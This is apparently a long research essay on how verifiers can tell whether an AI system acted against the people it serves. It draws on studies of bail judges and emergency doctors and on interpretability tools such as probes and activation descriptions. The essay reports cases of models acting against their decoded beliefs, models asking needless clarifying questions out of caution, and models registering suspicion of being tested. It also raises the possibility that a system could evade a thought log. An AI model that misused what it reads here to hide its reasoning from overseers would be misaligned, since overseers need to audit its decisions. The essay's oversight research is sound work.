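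De Oliveira and Lamba wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet extended their two tests, which use many sequences, in the same way. If a system chooses its own evidence, the verifier can use Makris and Renou's test on each sequence, but should be careful about applying a ceiling from a model in which the system doesn't choose what information it receives.

### When the system's beliefs are wrong

The limit on excuses and the no-improving-switch test both depend on the system's beliefs being accurate on average. Suppose the system wrongly believes that a quarter of all patients are allergic. It then values treating a patient with a 0.9 probability of infection at 0.75 × 8.8 − 0.25 × 40, or −3.4. It therefore withholds the drug from all 1,000 patients, and the principal loses about 7.8 each time. The system fails both tests even though each decision satisfies the belief-relative criterion.

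The central assumption of Caplin and Martin's theory is rational expectations, meaning that people understand how what they perceive, however little, relates to the consequences of their choices. They write that without some such constraint, a distorted enough perception of reality could explain any behaviour. They defend the assumption for familiar situations, where people have learned by trial and error what each choice tends to lead to. The defence is weaker for the clinic system because, when it withholds the drug, it never receives evidence of whether the patient would have reacted badly, so its mistake may persist.

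If a system fails one of these tests, and neither chance nor shared evidence explains the failure, either it acted against the principal's interests as judged by its own beliefs, or its unread beliefs were wrong on average.

The assumption can also make a bad system look good. If a system wrongly believed every patient was allergic and treated them all anyway, it would expect to do harm 1,000 times. Yet the records would show that switching all 1,000 decisions to any other action could not improve the results.

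The verifier can at least calculate how wrong the beliefs would have to be. For the system's beliefs to justify withholding the drug from 200 patients, its average credence in an allergy across all 1,000 must be at least 3.6%, when the true rate is 2%. Overestimating a rare condition by a factor of 1.8 is an ordinary mistake, so 200 withheld treatments are weak evidence of bad aims. Withholding the drug from all 1,000 patients would require an average credence of at least 18%, nine times the true rate, which could still be an honest mistake but a much larger one.

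A verifier can also raise the limit to allow for error. If the system might overestimate the allergy rate by up to half, its credences could add up to 30 instead of 20, and unread beliefs could excuse 166 decisions instead of 110. If it might overestimate by a factor of two, they could excuse 221, which is more than the 200 treatments the system withheld, so those would no longer count against it.

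The decoded beliefs help somewhat in choosing the allowance. If the system's 0.9 probability of infection is accurate, about 900 of the 1,000 patients should turn out to be infected. A count close to 900 would make it more plausible that the system's other beliefs are accurate, but only slightly, because the system may have learned from many cases of infection and very few of allergy.

The test on a single sequence does not depend on accurate beliefs in this way. De Oliveira and Lamba, who credit the point to Caplin, note that beliefs which fail to average out can justify only sequences that Bayesian beliefs could also justify, as long as both rule out the same states. A truly dominated sequence therefore remains indefensible even if the system's beliefs are badly wrong, provided that its actions did not affect what it learned. The system's beliefs need to be accurate only when the verifier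 draws conclusions from how often the system did something that would have been excusable once.

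## When people's choices looked wrong, were there hidden reasons?

Economists have run tests like these on judges and doctors, whose beliefs nobody can decode. Judges and doctors see things that never reach the records, so a researcher who thinks they chose badly has to ask what they might have known. The researcher can sometimes find out, because the outcomes became known or the decision-maker wrote down a reason.

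### Bail in New York

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes free until trial. Judges were asked to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) tests whether they used the available information about that risk well. It covers the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. They decided 243,118 cases, at least 5,000 each, and released about 74% of the defendants.

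The records give each defendant's age, race, charges and criminal history, but not what the judge saw or heard in the courtroom. They also can't show whether the roughly 26% of defendants whom the judges detained would have missed a court date if released.

In Rambachan's model, a judge weighs the cost F of releasing someone who then misses court against the cost D of detaining someone who would have appeared. She releases a defendant if the risk she sees is below a threshold:

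**t = D / (D + F)**

Rambachan proves that without further assumptions nobody can show that such a judge made a mistake. Suppose first that every recorded characteristic may affect how bad she thinks it is to detain or release a defendant. She can then have a different risk threshold for detaining each kind of defendant. If she releases risky burglars and detains safer shoplifters, she may think it worse to detain a burglar. Some set of thresholds will fit her decisions as long as, within each kind, the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as the released ones.

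If the missing outcomes may instead take any value, the judge's decisions again fit the model perfectly. She may have known that every defendant she detained would have missed court. She could have released everyone else, however risky, because she thought needless detention was far worse than a missed court date.

Testing the judge therefore requires two restrictions. The first, an exclusion restriction, is that only a few recorded characteristics affect how bad she considers each kind of mistake. Everything else, including anything only she noticed, may affect only her estimate of the risk. Rambachan tries several versions, including one in which race and age matter and one in which race and the seriousness of the charge do. He includes race so that, if a judge is biased, he does not mistake the bias for poor prediction.

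The second restriction limits what the missing outcomes could be. New York assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so within the same court and period, which judge a defendant gets is close to random. Lenient judges release more people and so reveal more outcomes. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of a low-risk group, and 5% of the whole group go free and miss court. Even if the other 10% would all have missed court, the total would be 15%. A stricter judge hears similar defendants, so the same 15% limit applies to them. She releases 60%, and 3% of the group go free and miss court. That leaves at most 12% of the group who were detained and would have missed court. Since she detained 40% of the group, this is at most 30% of the people she detained.

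### The misranking test

Now suppose the stricter judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age from a high-risk group, and 35% of them miss court. If her predictions are accurate, the average risk among people she releases can't be above her threshold, and the average among people she detains can't be below it. Her threshold would have to be at least 35% and at most 30%, which is impossible. She has therefore misranked the two groups, and would have done better to detain more of the high-risk group and release more of the other.

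Private information cannot excuse a judge who fails the test, because whatever she noticed about individual defendants helped her choose whom to release, and the failure rates of those she released already reflect it. The test is the no-improving-switch test with two changes. It assumes the missing outcomes have the values most favourable to her, and it lets her have any preferences the exclusion restriction allows.

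Grouping defendants by their full descriptions would have produced 134,062 categories with about four cases in each. Rambachan therefore trained a statistical model on defendants whom other judges had released, and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. A judge who predicts accurately passes however the researcher groups the cases, so a poor model would weaken the test but would not make such a judge fail.

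When he tested each of the 25 judges at the usual 5% level, 12 to 14 failed, depending on which characteristics he allowed to affect their preferences. After he corrected for false alarms across the 25 tests, between five and eight still failed. The headline result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes, applies only to these 25 busy judges.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, check the finding in two other ways. When they count new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges fail. Then, instead of relying on random assignment, they assume a limit on how much riskier the detained defendants could be than the released ones, and many judges still fail under a range of limits.

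The largest misrankings all involve defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, whom the judges treated as more alike than they were. Every judge passed when the test covered only the middle of the range. But the errors were not rare among the judges who failed before the correction, even when the test let their preferences depend on race and age. For the median judge in this group, about 31% of decisions would have to be set aside before any private information could justify the rest.

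### What the New York test still allows

One kind of hidden reason remains possible. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the judge may learn about in court but the data omit. If she is reluctant to detain parents of small children, and such parents also miss court more often, she would release risky people for a reason unrelated to predicting risk. The exclusion restriction rules this out by assumption, so a judge who fails the test may have predicted badly or may have cared about something the researchers did not allow for.

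This test too assumes that beliefs are accurate, so honest error also remains a possible explanation for failing it. Rambachan interprets a failure as a sign that the judge's predictions were wrong, and a judge who sincerely thought that high-risk and low-risk defendants were nearly alike may have chosen well given her beliefs. The New York result is strong evidence that judges predicted poorly, but we can learn little from it about whether any judge acted against her own beliefs.

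Some evidence also suggests that the judges knew useful things that the data omit. Rambachan estimates what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. Because the true outcomes are partly unknown, he compares the worst outcomes consistent with the data. Replacing the judges only at the extremes of predicted risk never harmed this worst-case outcome, and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them at every risk level made it up to 25% worse for some ways of weighing missed court dates against needless detention. One possible reason is that the judges had information the algorithm lacked about defendants in the middle of the range.

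### Reading the forms in Houston

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such information directly in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*. They studied 22,361 bail cases from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, one of 21 magistrates chose between a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, and a secured bond, which requires money up front. The magistrates often wrote their reasons on the hearing form.

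The researchers tried to predict each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an earlier warrant. For each magistrate, they collected every small tree that performed within 1% of the best one, which gave from seven to more than a thousand trees. They called a decision "unexplainable" if all of that magistrate's trees predicted it wrongly. About 18% of all decisions were unexplainable, with individual magistrates ranging from 2% to 33%.

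They then read the files of 100 unexplainable cases, and in every one they found a record error, a missing record from outside the county, or a detail that had come up at the hearing. On one form, someone had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate gave him a personal bond. Two family assault cases looked alike in the database, but the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other, where the violence was much worse.

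If the 100 files were a random sample, finding a reason in all of them means that probably no more than about 3% of the roughly 4,000 unexplainable decisions lack one. That could still be around 120 decisions.

But "unexplainable" here does not mean suboptimal, because the trees only predict what a magistrate will do. The researchers had no data on whether defendants later missed court or committed another crime. If a magistrate demanded money from every homeless defendant, those decisions would be perfectly explainable. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, the 15 most useful predictors included whether the defendant was African American, so some predictable decisions may deserve more scrutiny than the surprising ones.

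The reasons on the forms may not be the real ones either. The county requires magistrates to give reasons, orally or in writing, when they impose a secured bond, but not when they grant a personal bond. Someone who has to justify a decision can pick whichever detail supports it. Most hearings probably bring out some fact that the database lacks, so finding one in the file does not prove that it changed the outcome. One could check this by reading the forms for predictable decisions too. If those forms contain just as many details missing from the database, such details explain the unpredictable decisions much less than they seem to.

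Manchanda and colleagues also matched cases with similar records. Rulings in matched cases agreed 76% of the time when the same magistrate heard them, but only about 55% of the time when two different magistrates did. Details missing from the database should lower both figures, so the gap between them suggests that rulings depended on the magistrate as well as on hidden details, although the magistrates did not all hear quite the same mix of cases.

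### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital between 2010 and 2015, and could follow patients whether or not a doctor had tested them. A doctor who suspects a blocked artery in the heart can order a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the artery. Both are expensive, and catheterisation can cause serious harm. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, based on what the records showed when the patient arrived.

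Doctors' testing decisions often didn't match the model's predictions. Even in the group with the highest predicted risk, doctors tested only 38% of patients. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would have found 2,738 more blockages, about ten times as many as doctors found in the same sample.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible, and they could show why for some patients. Doctors usually look at an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the model's inputs did not include it. The researchers had ECGs for a subset of patients, and adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients, including every one of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. The doctors did have relevant information that the model lacked, so a verifier who trusted the model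 would have blamed them for many sensible decisions.

The researchers therefore used the model only to choose which groups to examine, and then counted what happened to the untested patients in them. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days is at least 2%. In the highest-risk group, which made up 0.15% of untested patients, 15.6% had such an event or died. If the doctors had known something reassuring about these patients, the rate should have been low.

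The doctors might still have recognised the danger and decided that the patients were too frail for treatment. But a doctor who suspects a blockage will order an ECG even for a frail patient, because it is cheap and guides other care. Many of the high-risk untested patients never had an ECG. They were also about as old as the tested patients, and on average ten years younger than those with a recorded reason to avoid treatment.

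A natural experiment supports the same conclusion. Staff on some hospital shifts order more tests than staff on others, and patients do not choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to die in the following year.

Doctors also tested many patients who had little to gain. About 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life saved. Being paid for each test could explain the excess testing, but not why the same doctors left high-risk patients untested. The researchers conclude that doctors relied on too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

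The missing ECGs suggest that the doctors predicted poorly but did not knowingly leave patients in danger. A doctor who sent a patient home without ever suspecting a heart attack did nothing wrong by her own beliefs.

### Why the findings fit together

The hospital study found both good hidden reasons and systematic mistakes in the same set of decisions. The ECG explained some of the disagreement between the doctors and the model, but the later deaths and heart attacks showed that it was only part of the explanation.

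The New York and Houston results are also compatible. If a judge always underrates the difference between safe and risky defendants, a decision tree can predict her decisions, so her mistakes would count as explained under the Houston method. A magistrate who releases one man because he had been in custody elsewhere has a good reason to depart from her usual rule. The New York test allows for any number of such reasons and can still show that her decisions as a whole rank defendants badly. She could have a good reason for every surprising decision and still be wrong in many routine ones.

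An action that departs from an AI system's usual behaviour stands out to a verifier, but it may be where the system had the best unread evidence. To find a systematic fault, the verifier also has to check ordinary cases against outcomes.

### What carries over to AI systems

A complete log of an AI system's inputs would contain much of what the Houston database lacked, including the defendant's remark about custody and the details of the assault. A log of the system's actual choice would also prevent errors like the two ticked boxes. These logs would still not include what the system learned in training.

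An AI system can also decide the same case again. Manchanda and colleagues point out that evaluators can run an algorithm on a huge number of cases but cannot find out how one judge would decide them all. In the clinic, the verifier could run the case many times with and without the line about the patient's bad reaction. If the system usually withholds the antibiotic with the line and gives it without, the line changed the decision. A written reason alone could not establish that. But the comparison would not show why the line mattered. It might have raised the system's credence in an allergy above 18%, or made the system avoid a treatment for which someone could blame it.

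Rerunning a case does not show how an untreated patient would have responded to the drug. With invented patients, the verifier decides the true state, so no outcome is missing. With real patients, the clinic could randomly assign them to two versions of the system, one of which treats more readily, and use the results to put limits on what the missing outcomes could have been, as Rambachan did with lenient judges.

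The verifier also has the advantage of knowing the principal's utility function. The New York researchers had to let each judge set her own threshold, so they could only compare her decisions with one another. In the clinic, the payoffs fix the threshold. Suppose the system treats a large group of patients whose probability of infection it accurately puts at 0.9, and clearly more than a fifth of them turn out to be allergic. No accurate unread belief could justify treating them all, and the verifier can conclude this without knowing anything about the untreated patients. This advantage disappears if the principal also cares about something missing from the utility function, as a judge may care about a defendant's children.

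Decoded beliefs could also help show whether a bad decision came from a wrong belief, which the human studies leave open. Suppose an AI system made bail recommendations with the same misrankings as the New York judges. If a probe found that the system thought the safest and riskiest defendants were nearly alike, it would have mispredicted their risk. If the probe found accurate risks and the system still favoured the riskier group, a mistaken view of the risk could not excuse it. The verifier would then have to look for an unread belief about something else.

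## How much can be read, and can a verifier tell that something is missing?

Finding an unread belief is easier than establishing that there isn't one. If a probe for allergy works on new patients, the information is in the system's activations, but if it fails, the system may still hold the belief at another layer or in a form this probe can't read.

### Why a failed probe proves little

Even a successful probe needs controls. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, trained probes to read whether a language model represented a request as ambiguous. The model saw three items and a one-line task, such as shipping the draft for Sam. Each clear request had an ambiguous twin with the same wording but different items. They retrained the probes on shuffled labels, which should reduce their accuracy to chance. They also tested the probes at a point in the prompt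 where the twins' activations were identical, so any success there had to come from a bug. Finally, they compared the probes with a predictor that saw only features of the prompt. A probe that does no better than this predictor may be picking up the wording instead of a belief.

A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because it depends on the probe as well as on the activations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this dependence. Its example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Claude Shannon's standard measure of information, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Anyone else can learn almost nothing from them.

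Let Y be a proposition, such as "the patient is allergic", let X be the activations, and let V be the set of decoders the verifier can use, such as all linear probes. Each decoder gives a probability for Y and pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any decoder in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without looking at the activations. The usable information is the difference:

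**I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)**

Suppose the system represents an allergy by setting two units to opposite values, +1 and −1, and no allergy by setting both to +1 or both to −1. All four combinations are equally common among the test patients, so half of them are allergic. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two values, so it can do no better than give every patient a 50% probability of having the allergy, and the usable information is zero. A probe that can multiply the two values reads the allergy perfectly and extracts a full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information of which little is usable.

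Xu and colleagues prove that a wider choice of decoders never raises either penalty, with or without access to the activations. For a yes-or-no proposition, the penalty without access, H_V(Y), is the same for every set of decoders that can output every constant probability. Restricting the decoders within such sets therefore cannot raise the usable information, which is the difference between the two penalties. Apart from sampling error, a probe that extracts 0.3 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.3 bits, but a probe that extracts nothing sets no upper limit on what they hold.

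Given enough cases, we can at least conclude from the failure of the best linear probe that linear probes can't read the belief at that layer. Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be estimated from a sample, with an error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases if the decoders are simple enough.

A more powerful probe carries the opposite risk. Computation can make information usable, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to how a model learns more easily from embeddings, the numerical codes a network computes for words, than from short runs of the words themselves. If the activations still contain most of the patient's file, a large probe trained on them could work out the allergy itself, and the verifier would then credit the system with a conclusion it had never drawn.

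The verifier may also look for the wrong proposition. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that the representations a network learns often don't match the natural variables of its subject, and that its competence is often spread over fragments that each work locally. A clinic system might have separate patterns for rashes after penicillin and for certain blood results instead of a single belief about allergies, so a probe for "allergic" could miss some of them. This is only a possibility for the clinic system, because Freeborn's cases come from well-defined domains such as geometry and algebra, and he leaves language models for separate treatment.

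### Present, decodable and used

Information is present if the activations vary with it, decodable if an available probe can extract it, and used if changing it would change what the system does. A belief can be decodable without being used. The models that Zavattari and colleagues studied often asked which item the user meant when the request was already clear. In four of the five model families, a probe showed that the model represented the request as clear even when it asked, and altering that representation did not change whether it asked.

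A tool can also fail to read information that a model is using. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. The model continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top readings. The word did appear there when the researchers asked the model when the events took place.

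A representation that never influences anything hardly counts as a belief. But a belief may affect some decisions and not others, so the verifier can't dismiss a decoded belief just because it had no effect on the action being judged.

### How far reading reaches

Language models encode facts that they don't express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked each of three small open models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or who married whom. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. They compared methods that used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call an answer true, with a linear probe on its activations.

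The probe ranked the answers better for every model and every type of question. On average it measured 40% more knowledge than the best output-based method (57% more for Google's Gemma, but only 14% more for Meta's Llama). In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

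A verifier who asks the clinic system about allergies a thousand times may therefore miss something that a probe would find. Gekhman and colleagues note that one successful probe is enough to show hidden knowledge exists, and they didn't search for the best one. A better probe could widen the gap they found, but a better way of questioning the model could narrow it.

These probes find only what someone has trained them to look for, but the Jacobian lens needs no list of facts. It estimates how much an activation would raise the chance of the model saying each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. In one experiment, Claude had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

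The lens can read only a small part of the activations, never more than 10% of their variance, a measure of how much they differ from one moment to another. This doesn't mean that 90% of the model's beliefs are hidden, because activations also carry routine information such as parts of speech. The readable part can also have a large influence despite its small share of the variance. When the researchers split the model's representations of concepts into the readable part and the rest, the readable part typically held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

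The lens also gives single words instead of propositions with probabilities. If "allergy" appeared on the list, the verifier would not know whether the system put the chance at 2% or 30%, or whether the allergy was the patient's or her mother's.

Descriptions in full sentences can answer some of those questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The method can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model thought the user's first language was probably Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training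 data.

The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variance in the originals, and some of the descriptions contained false statements. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions at neighbouring words. When the researchers edited a description to change a planned rhyme and fed the change back into the model, the edit worked about half the time.

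A claim about what the model believes can't be checked against a text. The researchers could only test whether the descriptions changed as expected, for instance by mentioning a suspicion of being tested more often when the model was in a test. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that this suspicion appeared in the descriptions for 26% of the transcripts from one coding test and under 1% of real conversations. He adds that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because the training examples came from a model asked to imagine one.

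The descriptions miss 20–40% of the variance, which could include the belief that matters. Training rewards descriptions that capture whatever varies most, but the lens experiments show that a small part of an activation can determine what a model reports. The system may therefore have considered an allergy even if the description doesn't mention one.

### Logging every attitude

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a much more complete record. He asks researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would list as many of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes as possible over time. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A verifier with such a log could put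 the logged credences directly into the formula for R.

One obstacle Chalmers describes is that a system may have infinitely many attitudes, which may make a full log impossible. If it believes that the patient is infected, it arguably also believes that the patient is infected or the moon is square, and so on without end. He suggests recording only active judgments or the most significant attitudes, or searching for attitudes that meet a chosen criterion. A search for beliefs that affect the payoffs would suit a verifier best, though it would still miss any possibility the verifier had not thought of.

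We also have no complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing and not another. Some theories are based on what the state correlates with, and others on what it leads the system to do. Theories based on correlation work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, while theories based on effects often don't settle what the belief is about. Many philosophers now combine the two, and researchers do something similar when they find a representation with a probe and then alter it to see what changes.

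Current methods each provide only part of a log. Probes usually need a separate training set with known answers for each proposition, and Chalmers doubts that they extend easily to goals or probabilities. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into millions of simpler features, find concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge more readily than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning is in sentences, but it may be inaccurate and leave out important steps. Work since Chalmers wrote has eased some of these limits. Okcu and colleagues decoded probabilities in a small grid world, and newer methods describe activations in sentences.

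Chalmers expects the work to take decades and warns that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade the log. Even without evasion, the verifier could not tell from the log alone whether it was complete, though the system's behaviour provides separate evidence.

### The screening-off test

Suppose the verifier has decoded some of the system's beliefs, B, and has a record of its inputs, X. The decoded beliefs screen off the action A from the inputs if, once we know B, the inputs no longer help to predict A:

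**P(A | B, X) = P(A | B)**

To test this, the verifier collects many cases, trains one model to predict the action from the decoded beliefs alone and another to predict it from those beliefs plus the inputs, and compares the two on new cases. The difference is a conditional form of usable information, the amount that X adds beyond B for a given set of predictors:

**I_V(X → A | B) = H_V(A | B) − H_V(A | B, X)**

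In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the infection probe returns 0.9 for every patient, and 60 of their files mention a past reaction to a drug. The system withholds the antibiotic from 54 of those 60 patients (90%) and from 47 of the other 940 (5%). If the inputs affected the action only through the belief about infection, the two rates would be about equal. Knowing whether a file contains such a note lowers the uncertainty about the action from 0.47 bits to 0.30. Something connected with the note, other than the decoded belief, therefore influenced the decision.

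The verifier could then add a probe for the belief about the allergy and repeat the test. If the note no longer predicts the action once both beliefs are held fixed, the allergy belief was what the first test was missing.

Without that probe, the verifier can't tell what kind of influence it was. It may have been a belief that the patient was allergic, or a learned habit of withholding drugs whenever a file contained any warning. If the patient's surname, rather than the note, had predicted the action, a bias would be the more likely explanation.

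The experiment by Zavattari and colleagues comes close to a real example. When a request was clear, the decoded belief was nearly always that it was clear. The models still asked questions about some of these requests and acted on others, and features of the prompt predicted which they would do. The researchers attribute the unnecessary questions in four of the model families to caution, which is closer to a habit than to an unread belief about the request.

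Noise in the probe can make a proposition seem to be missing when the verifier has only found an error in a reading. Suppose the infection probe returns 0.9 whenever the system's belief is between 0.3 and 0.95. A negative laboratory result will then predict withholding even with the reading held fixed, because it helps show where in that range the belief lies. The test is safer with inputs unrelated to infection. The verifier can also add a detail to half of the files at random, to check that the detail doesn't predict withholding only because it accompanies something else.

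If a test finds that the inputs add nothing to predictions made from the decoded beliefs, that result depends on the predictors used, just as a failed probe's result depends on the probe. A simple predictor may miss input details that matter only in combination. It is also hard for decoded beliefs to screen off the inputs exactly, which would mean that the inputs held no further information about the action once the beliefs were known. If a system chooses without randomness, its inputs fully determine its action, so the decoded beliefs can screen off the inputs only if they fully determine the action too.

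### The expertise test

A verifier can also look at outcomes. If the system withheld the drug mainly from patients who later turned out to be allergic, although its decoded beliefs about them looked the same as those about other patients, it probably had information that the verifier didn't.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test of this kind for human experts. The hypothesis they try to reject is that, among cases with the same recorded data, the expert's decisions are unrelated to the outcomes. Their procedure has four steps:

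1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical or nearly so.
2. Count how many of the expert's decisions in these pairs were wrong in light of the outcomes.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, and count the errors again. Repeat this for the whole data set many times.
4. Work out how often the shuffled decisions did better than the real ones, splitting ties at random.

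If the expert used only the recorded data, the swaps should make no systematic difference. If the real decisions almost always do better than the swapped ones, the expert had other information about the outcomes.

They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Doctors decided whom to admit. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, but omits others, including whether the patient takes blood thinners. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or would otherwise have met their definition of a bad outcome, which included returning to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

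The doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. A simple rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and missed hardly any more of the serious cases. But the doctors knew something the score left out. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased the errors in 42 pairs, reduced them in two, and made no difference in the rest. If the doctors had no other information, a split at least that lopsided in their favour would occur less than once in ten billion times.

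An expert can therefore have useful hidden information and still decide worse than a simple rule. The test detects the information without showing that the decisions were good.

For an AI system, the verifier can replace the recorded data with the decoded beliefs. Alur and colleagues allow something similar, since their recorded data may be just an algorithm's prediction. In the clinic, the verifier would pair patients with the same decoded beliefs and use the later allergy tests as outcomes. A pair counts only if exactly one patient was allergic and the system treated exactly one of the two. If the system withheld the drug from the allergic patient in 14 out of 15 such pairs, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance would be about 1 in 2,000. With only 20 allergic patients among 1,000, however, there can be at most 20 such pairs, so the test may easily miss a weaker effect.

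If the verifier also matches patients on their complete files, the test shows whether the system had information from elsewhere, such as an unlogged search. However, exact matches on complete files are rare. Even when patients were matched on only nine facts, 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the hospital's largest test were not identical, and Alur and colleagues say their method does not scale well to more detailed data.

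They also exclude cases where the decision changes the outcome. Treatment can affect whether a patient recovers, for example, but not whether she has an allergy. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose help may change how students do. If advisers' actions still predict outcomes after accounting for the college's records, the advisers may be using private knowledge to choose whom to help. But this doesn't prove that they chose well, partly because even help given at random could be correlated with outcomes if it affects them.

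### What passing both tests would show

Suppose the verifier runs both tests on the clinic system with the infection probe alone, using the recorded files as inputs and the allergy results as outcomes. Given enough cases, the tests would detect different things:

| What the infection probe misses | Does the file still predict the action? | Does the action predict allergies? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate belief about allergy, formed from the file | Yes | Yes |
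| A mistaken belief about allergy, formed from the file | Yes | No |
| A bias against patients with certain surnames | Yes | No |
| An accurate belief from an unlogged search | No | Yes |
| The same belief about every patient | No | No |
| A belief about allergy that the system ignores | No | No |

If the answer is no in both columns, it is much less plausible that the system withheld the drug because of something unusual in one patient's notes, which is a common excuse. A system that served the principal and found strong signs of an allergy in some files would withhold the drug from those patients, so its actions would vary with the files. Since its actions don't vary, either the system's credence in an allergy hardly ever crosses the 18% threshold, or the system does not act on that credence.

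That conclusion holds only for influences that were common enough to appear in the sample. A warning that occurs in one file in 5,000 has about an 82% chance of being absent from 1,000 files. Neither test can detect a belief that never varies, such as a mistaken belief that every patient is allergic or that the whole clinic is a simulation. The verifier would have to probe for such a belief directly or change the conditions that sustain it.

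Passing both tests is much weaker evidence in favour of a system that treats everyone. Suppose it believes some patients have a 30% chance of being allergic and treats them anyway. This belief has no effect on its actions, so the file doesn't predict whom it treats, and its actions don't predict who is allergic. The infection probe would account for its behaviour perfectly. Yet by the system's own beliefs, each of those treatments would do 5.8 worth of harm, and the verifier could discover this only by reading the belief the system ignored.

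## Do language models act against their decoded beliefs?

In several recent experiments, researchers decoded a belief from a language model and found that the model's action did not fit it. The model may have failed to act on what it believed, or it may have acted on another belief that the researchers had not decoded.

### Moves that lose to the model's own estimate

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in simple games against an opponent. In each round, both players chose A or B at the same time. The model could see how many points each combination of moves would give each player, but it had to infer the opponent's strategy, a fixed probability of playing A, from a history of up to 30 rounds. Just before the model chose its next move, a linear probe estimated the opponent's strategy from the model's activations.

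The researchers compared the model's choice with the best response to the decoded belief, which is the move with the highest expected payoff if that belief is correct. The best response earned more in about 95% of 1,000 games. For Llama, the best response achieved 96% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy would have allowed.

The researchers scored the probabilities that a model gave to the two moves, so the best response came out ahead even when the model gave the better move a probability of 90%. The 95% figure is therefore not the share of games in which the models chose the wrong move. Llama's play was about a third of the way from coin-tossing to ideal play. A coin toss gives the worse move a probability of one half, so Llama must have given it about one third on average, when games are weighted by their stakes. The researchers reached the same conclusion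 when they scored only the model's most likely move.

The scoring largely addresses the objection that the models might have known something about the opponent that the probe missed. It measures each choice by its expected payoff against the opponent's true strategy. If a model had accurate extra knowledge, using it would have earned at least as much on average as playing the best response to the decoded belief, but the models earned less. Similarly, the later allergy tests in the clinic show whether withholding the drug was a good policy, but not what the system thought.

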